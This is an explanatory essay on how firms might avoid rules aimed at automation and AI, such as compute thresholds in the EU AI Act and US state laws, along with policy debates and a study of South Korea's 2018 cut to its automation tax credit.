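# How firms reclassify and restructure to escape rules aimed at automation

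## The rules that single out automation, and the ways firms respond

Some rules apply only to automation. A government may shrink a tax credit for firms that buy robots, as South Korea has done, or impose obligations on any company that trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation. Firms have often responded to such selective rules with regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business so that a lighter rule applies while its economic substance stays much the same. For example, Chrysler designed a small vehicle for 2001 so that US regulators would class it as a light truck rather than a passenger car, because light trucks faced lighter environmental requirements. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) retell the case in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, which studies how companies might treat the European Union's AI Act in the same way.

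Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants, and a new law requires a notice and a human review whenever such a ranking influences who gets the job. The employer can comply, or it can stop using the software or use it for fewer vacancies. It can also reclassify, which means changing the legal label on a worker, an expense, a product or a firm so that another rule applies. For example, it can call the ranking a "summary for recruiters" and keep using it as before. It can restructure, which means changing entities, contracts, locations or the division of work so that the rule no longer applies. For example, it can hand the screening to a separate company or to an office in another state. Or it can misreport, by telling the regulator that it doesn't rank applicants when it still does.

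Misreporting is evasion, which breaks the rule. Avoidance escapes the rule while complying with its letter, as the employer would if it moved the screening to a place the law does not reach. Avoision falls on the border between the two and is lawful on its face but contrary to the rule's purpose. Yew and colleagues count a practice as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the AI Act, runs against the Act's intent in some way, and makes economic sense for the firm. The conflict with intent is the hardest of these to establish, because the Act aims both to protect people and to encourage innovation. A company that contrives to qualify for the exemption for open-source models can always reply that it is innovating as the legislators hoped. An anti-avoidance rule, which lets an authority disregard an arrangement made to escape a rule, does not settle such a dispute but gives the authority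 the power to decide it.

A response can also be real, changing what the firm does, or on paper, changing only what the firm reports or calls it. Real responses are not always good ones, and Yew and colleagues give an example from farming. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers turned to nuclear radiation and mutagenic chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. The new methods perhaps removed none of the risks that had worried the legislators. Chrysler's light truck falls somewhere in between, since the company altered a design, but hardly enough to turn a car into a truck.

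Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision under the AI Act, which was new when they wrote, and they support many of their hypotheses with precedents from other fields. Most of the AI manoeuvres they describe are therefore predictions, and the stronger evidence of how firms behave comes from older areas of law.

### When it pays to stay below a threshold

Many rules begin at a threshold: a number, such as assets, revenue or computation, above which extra duties begin. A threshold is a notch if the total cost of regulation jumps at once when a firm crosses it, instead of rising gradually. Let T be the threshold, and let S be the size, somewhere above T, that a firm would choose if the rule did not exist. Write P(S) for the firm's profit at that size, P(T) for its profit if it stops just short of the threshold, and R for the added cost of regulation. The firm stays below if

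P(S) − P(T) < R

or, in words, if the profit from growing past the threshold is less than the added cost of regulation.

The condition holds back only firms that would otherwise have ended up slightly above T. They give up little by stopping at T, so even a modest R is enough to deter them, whereas a firm that would have grown to ten times T pays R and keeps growing. No firm has a reason to choose a size just above T, and a larger R widens the range of sizes that firms avoid. If the cost instead started at zero and rose gradually, a firm slightly above T would owe only slightly more than one below it, and the empty range of sizes would disappear.

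Yew and colleagues cite estimates that bringing an AI system into line with the AI Act can cost as much as €400,000, and that the Act may add up to 17% to development costs. If growing past some threshold would bring a firm €300,000 but also require it to spend €400,000 on compliance, the firm does better to stay small. The same cost would matter little to a firm that expects to gain €30 million.

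This assumes that the firm actually stays small. With a paper response, the firm keeps P(S) and pays only F, the cost of the disguise, which covers the lawyers, the extra company, the awkward contract and the risk of a penalty. Disguise is more profitable than compliance whenever F is less than R, however large the firm, so a paper response can attract companies that would never shrink. Heavy fines raise F for outright evasion but much less for avoision, which stays within the letter of the law. Yew and colleagues see this as the attraction of avoision under an Act with penalties of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue.

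When many firms stay below a threshold, the data contain more firms just below it, and fewer just above it, than a smooth distribution would. This pattern, called bunching, is good evidence that firms respond to the threshold. But bunching in reported figures is not enough by itself to distinguish firms that stopped growing from firms that adjusted their reports.

### How lawmakers came to count computation

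The best-known thresholds in AI law concern training compute, the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, not its speed. The totals are so large that laws write them as powers of ten, and 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25.

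For language models that use the transformer, the most common design, engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number of active parameters.

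The formula describes the main training run, called pre-training. Developers then refine the model in further stages, and how the law counts those stages is disputed. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, there was no agreed standard for measuring training compute when the article appeared, and the usual estimates covered only the final pre-training run.

According to the same article, regulators like the measure anyway because compute is objective, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, because large training runs cost millions of dollars. But a developer chooses both N and D in advance, so it knows before spending anything whether a run will exceed the threshold. Staying under the threshold is therefore easier for a developer than for a bank with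 a size threshold, whose balance sheet changes with what its customers do.

Compute is also only a stand-in for what a model can do. Distillation, for instance, trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, giving it much of the larger model's ability with less computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts this limitation and recommends using a compute threshold to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, are more sceptical, and complain that the EU and the United States picked different figures without explaining either. The American figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked.

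### The triggers in December 2026

The EU AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), South Korea's AI Basic Act and New York City's Local Law 144 already apply, at least in part. South Korea's science ministry has promised a grace period of at least one year. During that period it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving loss of life, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026).

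Two more laws start on 1 January 2027: the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Colorado law replaces the state's 2024 AI act. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay it, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

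Under the EU Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The most capable of these models are classed as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A provider places an AI system or model on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses a system.

| Law | What sets it off | Kind of trigger | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | An "AI system": machine-based, with some autonomy, inferring from inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Description | Yew and colleagues |
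| EU AI Act, Article 51 | A general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Number, as a presumption | *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* |
| California SB 53 | A broadly trained, general model above 10^26 FLOP; more duties if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Number; who the firm is | Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | A foundation model above 10^26 operations, with a link to New York; more duties above $500 million in revenue, affiliates included | Number; who and where the firm is | New York State Senate |
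| South Korea AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 FLOP or more, cutting-edge technology, and likely wide and significant impact on fundamental rights, all together | Number and description | Shin & Kim |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about a person's access to work, housing, credit or similar goods | Description | Colorado General Assembly |
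| New York City Local Law 144 | A tool whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion | Description | New York City Council |

Firms can avoid a rule based on a compute threshold by staying below it, either by using less computation or by counting less of it. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn imagine developers who stop training a model at the threshold and leave it more error-prone than necessary, though they name no developer that has done so. Staying below the threshold helps a firm less under Article 51 than under California's law, because the European Commission can place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk category if its capabilities warrant it, and a provider above that threshold can argue that its model does not belong there. California's 10^26 threshold is a plain cut-off, which the state's Department of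 Technology must review by 1 January 2027.

Even the laws with numerical thresholds depend partly on descriptions. New York's compute threshold applies only to foundation models, which have broad training data, a general design and a wide range of possible tasks. The developer of a very large but specialised model could therefore argue that the law doesn't cover it, without disputing the compute count. South Korea's rule for large models is even less precise, because a model has to meet every condition in the table and two of them are matters of judgement. Shin & Kim gives the South Korean threshold as "10^26 or more", while the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* gives it as "exceeding" 10^26. That difference will probably never decide a case, but a dispute over whether a model counts as cutting-edge easily could.

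When a rule applies to systems that fit a description, with no threshold to stay under, a firm can try to escape it by changing the product or how the product is described. Yew and colleagues predict a tactic called the human veneer, in which a company places a person between the AI and the decision, then argues that a system which only gives advice has no real autonomy and so is not an "AI system". The argument looks weak against Article 3(1), which lists recommendations among the outputs of an AI system and refers to "varying levels of autonomy". It has better prospects under Local Law 144, where coverage depends on how much a tool assists the person who decides.

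Colorado's legislators seem to have anticipated nominal human review. Under SB 26-189, an output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, and the statute lists ranking, scoring and recommending as examples. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore still covered when a recruiter simply approves whoever it puts at the top. The statute relies more on labels for chatbots that answer consumers' questions. These are excluded if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. The company writes this policy itself, so any real limit has to come from the conditions on intention and configuration, which are much harder for an outsider to check.

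Some triggers depend on a firm's revenue, location, role or purpose, and the obvious way to escape these is to restructure. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's law originally used compute to decide which developers were large, but the legislature substituted California's revenue test. A developer that wants to escape the heavier duties now has to consider its accounts and corporate structure. Splitting the company in two will not help by itself, because the RAISE Act adds up the revenue of all affiliates, meaning all entities under common control. Working closely with an independent partner under contract may help, since a contract need not amount to control. The test also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company that grows very quickly can release a powerful model before it counts as large.

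According to the International Trade Administration, South Korea requires a foreign provider without a Korean office to appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three thresholds: total yearly revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily Korean users. A provider must stay below all three to avoid the requirement, the reverse of the country's rule for large models. Under the EU Act, a firm's role matters more than its size. Providers have most of the duties, which gives a company a reason to present itself as only a deployer of someone else's system.

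Purpose is the easiest of these tests to stretch. The EU Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and New York exempts universities for academic work on AI. Yew and colleagues note that Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the international whaling rules. They also mention American companies that failed to defend commercial work against patent claims by calling it experimental. Japan issued its own research permits, whereas the companies had to persuade a court.

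## Four views on whether such rules can hold

Most people who write about these rules expect firms to look for ways around them. They disagree about how much that matters and whether lawmakers should redefine what the rules cover, close gaps in the existing definition, tie coverage to companies, or stop writing rules specifically for automation.

### Firms will escape bright lines

The case against numerical thresholds is most developed in banking. Todd Zywicki's *Regulatory Tripwires*, a May 2026 white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, examines the thresholds in the Dodd-Frank Act. Congress passed the act after the 2008 financial crisis. Once a bank's assets exceed $10 billion, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervises it, and the act's Durbin Amendment caps the fees it earns on debit card payments. A bank that grows from $10 billion to $10.1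 billion therefore takes on both burdens after growing by only 1%.

Zywicki expects banks to react as any business would, by slowing their growth, splitting up operations, rearranging their balance sheets, or merging with a rival to spread the fixed costs over more assets. His estimates of those costs come from *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, in which Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) inferred them from how banks bunch below the thresholds.

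He also objects to how Congress chose the numbers. According to ICLE's *The Trouble With Bright Lines in Financial Regulation*, a shorter version of the argument, the Durbin threshold reportedly started at $1 billion and rose tenfold to secure the amendment's passage. Congress did not index it to inflation, so it now applies to roughly 130 institutions, up from about 80. A threshold for reporting cash transactions has stood at $10,000 since the early 1970s, when it was worth more than $75,000 in today's money. Arbitrary numbers also make avoision harder to identify. If nobody can explain why the line is at $10 billion, it is hard to show that a bank that stops at $9.9 billion is defeating the rule's purpose.

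ICLE would keep thresholds but wants regulators to index them, review them and replace single cutoffs with graduated bands. Bands would split one large jump in cost into several small ones, so fewer firms would gain by staying just below a threshold. ICLE also wants supervisors to assess risk directly. Silicon Valley Bank and two other banks failed in March 2023 because of concentrated deposits, weak liquidity and poor risk management, none of which shows up in a figure for total assets.

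Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at Cohere, a company that develops language models, was an early critic of thresholds in AI. Her 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, is the basis of Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers. Compute thresholds are based on the assumptions that more compute makes a model more capable and that a more capable model is more dangerous. Cohere disputes both. Developers can also raise capability with cleaner data, a new design, or better ways of refining a model after its main training run. Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small model can still use a lot of compute if it processes enough data.

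Cohere argued that a model's danger depends on its training data, the setting in which people use it, and the developer's safety work. Doctors have direct evidence linking low birth weight to harm, but regulators have nothing comparable for a FLOP count. Cohere feared that developers would focus on staying under the threshold and neglect the risk. Its proposed remedies were milder than its criticism: thresholds that change over time, additional measures, and clearer rules for counting FLOPs.

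Yew and colleagues extend the argument from the numbers in rules to their wording. They sort possible avoision of the EU AI Act into three tiers, by how much of the Act a firm accepts as applying to it.

| Tier | The firm's position | Manoeuvres that Yew and colleagues predict |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The Act does not apply at all | Putting a person or a layer of conventional software between the AI and its users; running the AI abroad and sending only a processed result into the EU |
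| Exemptions | The Act applies in general, but an exemption covers this work | Organising commercial work as research; "open-washing", or releasing a model as open source while withholding what others need to use it |
| Categories | The Act applies, but in a lighter category | Presenting a system for schools as a general-purpose model; choosing tests on which a model looks weak; keeping the FLOP count down; passing the provider's role to someone else |

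Firms have less to gain at each successive tier, from escaping every duty at the first to only reducing their duties at the third. The third tier offers the most openings, though, because the Act sorts AI by type, by risk and by the role of each company. A customer that changes a system's intended purpose can take on the provider's duties, so the provider gains by describing that purpose as narrowly as it can. The customer, in turn, can steer the system with written prompts instead of retraining it, then argue that it has made no "substantial modification". Yew and colleagues call this finger-pointing. They cite Microsoft as a precedent, because it responded to questions about students' data under EU privacy law by arguing that the school was the responsible party.

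Some of these manoeuvres look much less promising than others. To prevent circumvention, the Act's introductory recitals extend it to foreign firms whose systems produce output intended for use in the EU. Yew and colleagues reply that if a person abroad makes the final decision, the output that reaches the EU may no longer be the AI's. They also concede that no court had interpreted the Act when they wrote, and that judges could make some of the manoeuvres they describe implausible. Their taxonomy identifies ways firms might avoid the Act but doesn't estimate how many will try. They want to keep the Act and use technical standards to settle, for example, what counts as open source and how to count compute when training is spread over many devices.

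### A threshold only has to be a good first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these facts. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute correlates with a model's loss (the size of its prediction errors), loss with capability, and capability with risk. Because each correlation is imperfect, they call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

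Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models need closer scrutiny. A regulator can measure compute cheaply and early, while a model's capabilities are a better guide to its risk but are difficult to test. They therefore argue that cruder measures should trigger less costly and less final duties. A developer that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The test results, rather than the FLOP count, should then determine most of the safeguards. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. Heim and Koessler argue that Hooker misjudges this function of thresholds and misdescribes the laws that already use them.

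This is a good answer to the charge that a threshold includes harmless models, because the developer of a harmless model has to do little more than some testing. It is a weaker answer to avoidance, because nobody applies the second test to dangerous models kept below the threshold. On avoidance, Heim and Koessler argue instead that, with a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a less capable model, and so probably a less risky one. A developer that stays below the threshold has then made a real change, which gives the regulator part of what it wanted. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate, because a developer can lower it while barely changing what the model can do.

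The words "given design and training method" matter because methods improve. Heim and Koessler treat such gains as natural progress, distinct from circumvention, and would update the threshold to keep up. That distinction helps in judging a developer's motives, but it makes little difference to the regulator's coverage, because a model that gained its ability through a more efficient method is just as far outside the law as one that a developer deliberately kept below the threshold.

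They are also not very concerned about how compute is measured. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote, a rate that would cover the tenfold gap between the EU and American thresholds in about 20 months, so small differences in counting would soon be irrelevant to a developer at the frontier. They estimated that the computing for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, and for a run of 10^26 about $70 million. The protection these costs give small developers weakens over time, because the computing power a dollar buys was doubling roughly every two years.

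*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses avoidance more explicitly. It accepts that companies might find "creative ways" to account for their compute, and that data centres could move to places with lighter rules. One remedy it discusses is monitoring compute use below the threshold as well, so that regulators can notice when a developer splits a training run or outsources part of it. Another is letting an agency change the threshold before taking public comments.

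The article also argues against regulating by capability alone. Companies can game capability tests too, by training a model to do badly on known questions or by choosing an evaluator whose methods suit them. And a developer can't be sure how capable a model will be until it has trained it, when it is too late to impose precautions on the training.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose a patch for each of four groups of techniques that save training compute, including distillation. The patches usually add the saved compute back when a regulator counts the total. For models built from other models, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for a saving of up to about ten times. A developer that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to distill a model could then have it counted as up to 2 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. They acknowledge that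 their estimates of the savings come from experiments not designed to measure them, so a developer would have good grounds for disputing any particular multiplier.

The defenders disagree about whether to count fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main run. Heim and Koessler would leave it out because they found that it usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and because measuring every adapted version again would burden many companies. The EU Act's recitals include it, along with the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that the United States count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. This would create a second threshold, and a developer could keep its fine-tuning from being counted by stopping at 14%.

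Pistillo and Villalobos wrote about the now revoked Executive Order 14110, but their method would work on any law with a compute threshold. They also illustrate how quickly such a law can start to matter. In July 2024, Cohere wrote that no existing model was likely to reach the thresholds then in force, but by the end of that year about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP.

### Regulate the company instead of the model

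The filter works best when large training runs are what make models better. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when models improved this way, training required huge amounts of chips and energy, so governments could see who was doing it and roughly predict what the resulting model could do. Those advantages shrink when developers find other ways to improve their models.

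Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan draw a more radical conclusion in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They propose that the law should apply to the large companies at the frontier, whatever models they are training. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office.

They accept that the law often uses proxies, but they object that this one is going out of date. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That same month OpenAI released o1. Much of its improvement came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and from the time it spent reasoning before it replied. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, but the bill would almost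 certainly not have covered it.

Counting has also become harder. By mid-2025 industry observers put the later stages of training at 10 to 20% of the total, up from the 1% that was once typical. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that lawmakers would have to answer. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice? If a model goes on learning after its release, when does training end? If a covered model produces a more efficient design, does the law also cover a successor that uses the design and stays below the threshold? Each question has several defensible answers, and a developer close to the threshold has a reason to choose the one that gives the lowest total. The regulator then has to audit the developer's training, at some expense and with little gain in safety.

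They reject a law that would apply only to models with dangerous properties, because it would reward developers for not looking for any. They also reject regulating uses instead, because that would spread the burden over the whole economy. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that covered AI that makes decisions affecting access to jobs. Since a social network's algorithm determines who sees a job advertisement, a business that posted one might have had to write an impact assessment.

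The positive case starts from a comparison of banks with drug companies. A medicine that has left the factory doesn't normally become more dangerous because of what its maker does later, so it makes sense to approve medicines one at a time. But a failure inside a bank can make a sound product risky overnight, so American law regulates many banks and insurers as institutions. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that AI developers are more like banks. The amount of compute used to train one model doesn't measure the risk that a spy will steal the developer's methods, that an employee will sabotage its safety systems, or that dozens of small models will do together what none could do alone.

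Ball and Ramakrishnan present the proposal mainly as a better fit to risk, but it would also remove much of the incentive to avoid the rules. A company that distils a model, or moves compute from training to use, may bring that model below a compute threshold while the company's total spending stays about the same. Their sample text covers any person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and suggest that legislators could count only spending on compute or combine the two tests.

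Such a rule still sets a threshold, and it still depends on how a company describes its work. A company spending $1.1 billion could book some of its research as product engineering. It could also move a project to an affiliate, because the sample definition refers to a single entity, although the paper mentions closely related groups elsewhere. The small number of frontier developers in the United States helps Ball and Ramakrishnan's case most. They put it at five to ten, and a regulator can watch ten companies closely.

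California and New York have since combined the two approaches by pairing a compute threshold with a revenue test. Another form of company-level regulation is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules have the force of law for its members. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering one whose rules would bind every frontier developer. That plan would also need to define "frontier developer".

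### Do not single out automation

The fourth group would rather not create a special category that firms then have a reason to escape. Its most forceful members write about tax. In *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*, first published in the South Korean newspaper *Chosun Ilbo*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes taxes on automation, compute and the tokens a model processes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has discussed a token tax. ITIF argues that a firm would pay more the more it used AI to cut waste or develop products, and that the cost would be hardest on small firms. It says governments that need money should broaden their existing taxes instead.

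ITIF also doubts that they will need it for this reason. In its model, labour starts with 57% of national income. Tax revenue would fall below the previous year's level only if that share dropped to 52% within a single year, and the tax base would keep weakening over a decade only if the share fell to about 21%. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, also for ITIF, adds that most of the share labour has lost so far has gone to housing and the self-employed, which a tax on compute would miss.

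Others have objected to the design of particular taxes. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that the two aims of an AI tax, slowing the use of AI and raising money, conflict, because a tax that raises a lot of money has probably not slowed AI much. In 2026 Senator Ron Wyden proposed a low single-digit tax on the gross revenue of data centres. The Cato Institute (2026) replied that a tax on revenue does not account for whether a firm can pay. At a rate of 3%, a data centre with $100 million in revenue and $2 million in profit would owe $3 million, one and a half times its profit.

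Little of this concerns avoidance. ITIF would consider a token tax a mistake even if nobody could avoid it, so evidence that firms comply would not change its view. Ostertag's prediction that a compute tax would drive investment abroad is relevant both to whether the tax is a good idea and to whether firms would avoid it.

An older objection to robot taxes is that no tax code can define a robot. A welding arm in a car factory clearly qualifies. But dishwashers, supermarket self-checkouts and payroll programs also do work that people once did, and a definition broad enough to include them would extend the tax to much ordinary equipment. A narrow definition that required, say, a moving arm would encourage manufacturers to build the same automation without one. The objection is weaker against taxes on compute or tokens, which a company can count, though someone still has to decide whose operations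 to count and where.

For AI regulation in general, this view rests on the principle of technological neutrality. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) identify three ideas under that name: the law should treat technologies alike if they do the same job, be general enough to survive technical change, and not steer innovation towards one method or another. They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank, and the project had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, among others.

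A technology-neutral rule treats technologies that do the same job alike, so a firm gains nothing by relabelling one as another. Meyers and colleagues give an example from EU telecoms law, where a 2002 definition covered services that mainly conveyed signals over a network. Internet calling services fell outside it because they ran as software on top of the network, so they did the same job as telephone companies with fewer obligations. Complaints about this continued until a new code removed the distinction. Meyers and colleagues see the AI Act's compute thresholds as a similar departure from neutrality, and recommend that the EU's AI Office reconsider them.

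They say that the principle has limits. Sometimes a law has to be specific so that firms cannot game it, and general principles can be harder for small companies to apply. The AI Act singles out one broad technology. A neutral rule has fewer boundaries to exploit, but its wording is looser, and it depends heavily on firms discussing hard cases with the regulator in good faith.

### Where the views agree, and what divides them

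The disagreement is narrower than the four positions suggest. Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* observes that industry and government mostly agree that the law should recognise a separate category for the most advanced AI systems. ICLE, Heim and Koessler, and Ball and Ramakrishnan all accept thresholds in principle and expect them to need updating. Even Meyers and colleagues call relying on a measurable threshold understandable. ITIF stands apart because it rejects the taxes outright. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold itself, while California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment.

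Much of the remaining disagreement depends on facts, such as whether firms change what they do or only what they report, and how many of them respond. A bank that adjusts only its reported figures leaves the regulator with a worse picture than before. A threshold used as a first filter can miss a few firms just below it and still be useful, but with five to ten frontier developers in the country, missing even one is serious.

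The most important question about compute thresholds is whether staying below one makes a model less capable. If Heim and Koessler are right that it usually does, that loss will deter some evasion. If distillation and similar techniques keep the loss small, Pistillo and Villalobos will have to keep adding patches, and the case for regulating companies becomes stronger.

Whether rules without numbers hold depends on whether firms can stretch the descriptions in them. This problem affects supporters of neutrality, who want broad functional definitions, as much as the drafters of the AI Act. It also matters whether firms can move the activity itself to another country. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments face a trade-off. If each country writes its own rules, companies can choose among them, but if companies cannot escape any of them, they face conflicting demands. Groups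 of like-minded countries may try to harmonise their laws, but their interests differ and the stakes are high.

The last question is whether an authority can apply the law to what firms do, whatever they call it, and reach decisions that survive in court. All three proposals depend on this. Zywicki wants supervision to track risk, Ball and Ramakrishnan want to regulate the organisation behind the model, and Yew and colleagues want standards based on more than appearances. New York's rule that affiliates must add their revenues together is an easy case, because ownership leaves records. To decide whether a recruiter really reviewed a ranking or merely approved it, an authority would have to find out how closely the recruiter examined it.

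## Do firms change what they do or only what they report? The South Korean automation credit

In 2018, South Korea cut a tax credit that helped companies buy robots. Small firms kept the full credit and larger ones lost part of it, so economists can compare the two groups to see how firms respond when automation becomes more expensive. Newspapers called the cut a robot tax, although South Korea has never taxed robots. The Korea Times (2025), in an opinion piece opposing the idea, reported that people in the country were again proposing a robot tax or a tax on AI tokens.

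The main study of the cut to the credit has good evidence on one real response, the number of robots firms installed, but almost none on whether firms changed their size class on paper or claimed their machines under a different heading.

### How the credit worked

The credit dates from 2002. A company that bought automated equipment could subtract a percentage of the price from its corporate income tax and carry any unused amount forward for up to five years. In August 2017 Yoon Sung-won's *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* reported that the new government of President Moon Jae-in planned to reduce the credit. The new rates applied from 2018.

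| Size of firm | Credit in 2017 | Credit from 2018 | Effect on a $100,000 purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% | None |
| Medium | 5% | 3% | Loses $2,000 |
| Large | 3% | 1% | Loses $2,000 |

These rates come from Braun (2026), a doctoral dissertation titled *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*. Its first chapter, written with four co-authors, is the main study of the reform. Some other accounts get the rates wrong. ITIF, for example, reports that the credit for large firms fell from 7% to 3%, but large firms never received 7%.

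Braun gives the example of a medium-sized firm that earns $400,000 before tax and owes 24% of it, or $96,000. The firm spends $100,000 on automated equipment. Under the old credit rate it subtracted $5,000 and paid $91,000. Under the new rate it subtracts $3,000 and pays $93,000, so the same equipment costs it $2,000 more. A robot made in South Korea cost about $22,000 on average in those years, so the difference came to about $440 per robot.

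Robots are only a small part of the list of eligible equipment, which also includes computers for product design, printers, modems, order-management software, air compressors, automatic warehouses, and machines whose main function a microprocessor controls. Some entries are exact. For example, high-speed spinning equipment has to run at 6,000 metres a minute or more. Others are loose enough that a company could describe a fairly ordinary machine as automated.

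The cut gave larger firms less reason to label other equipment as robots. A true robot tax would instead give firms a reason to disguise their robots as other equipment, and the Korean reform can't show whether they would do so.

The South Korean automation credit can, in principle, show whether firms disguise their size. To count as small, a firm needed total assets below 500 billion won (about $450 million) and turnover below a limit set for its industry: 80 billion won for drinks, 100 billion for food, chemicals, electronics and cars, and 150 billion for clothing, metals and furniture. A firm that was not small counted as medium-sized if its turnover in the previous three years was below 300 billion won, and as large otherwise.

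A small firm also had to be independent. It lost its status if a corporation with assets of 500 billion won or more owned it, if any of its affiliates exceeded the limits for small firms, or if it belonged to a business group whose cross-investments and debt guarantees the law restricts. If a manufacturer with 400 billion won in turnover set up a small subsidiary to buy its robots, the subsidiary would not get the 7% rate, because its parent is too big. Splitting the manufacturer into several equal companies would not work either, because Korean law adds together the turnover of related companies, much as New York's RAISE Act adds up the revenue of affiliates. But none of these tests affects an independent firm that keeps its turnover just under the limit.

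### Fewer robots, less investment and an uncertain effect on jobs

Holtmann, Braun and colleagues published the study in 2025 as a discussion paper, *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*. The figures below come from the revised version in Braun's dissertation.

The study's only direct data on robots come from the International Federation of Robotics, which collects figures from robot suppliers and national robotics associations. These data help separate changes in what firms do from changes in what they report, because the way a company describes a purchase on its tax return doesn't affect how many robots a supplier reports having sold.

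Braun and her co-authors compared Korean industries with the same industries in Japan between 2014 and 2021. They measured how much robot installations changed in each country after 2018 and took the difference as the effect of the reform. This difference-in-differences method assumes that installations in the two countries would have followed parallel trends without the reform. They estimated that Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots a year than they would have without the reform. ITIF's figure of 28% comes from the 2025 version of the paper. A simpler model, based on the absolute number of robots, gave a fall of 547 per industry per year, but too imprecisely to rule out no effect.

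Within South Korea, robot installations also fell more in industries where a larger share of firms lost part of the credit. Each additional percentage point of affected firms was associated with about 33 fewer robots installed a year, or 4.2% of the average before the reform.

The federation's figures do not identify the buyers, so for individual firms the study used Orbis, a database of company accounts. Because Orbis doesn't record robot purchases, Braun and her co-authors used total investment in fixed assets, including intangible ones such as software. They matched affected firms with unaffected ones of the same industry and legal form and of similar age, assets, staff costs and past investment. Two such firms could receive different rates because only one belonged to a business group. After the reform, yearly investment by the affected firms fell by about 3 percentage points of total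 assets relative to their matches.

This average combines very different results for firms that could raise money easily and firms that could not. The study sorted them with an index based on size and age, in which older and larger firms count as financially unconstrained.

| Change after 2018, relative to unaffected firms | All affected firms | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, in points of total assets | −2.8 | +0.3 (not significant) | −5.5 |
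| Number of employees | +2% (not significant) | +4% | +2% (not significant) |
| Total staff costs | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Turnover | +1% (not significant) | +6% | +1% (not significant) |

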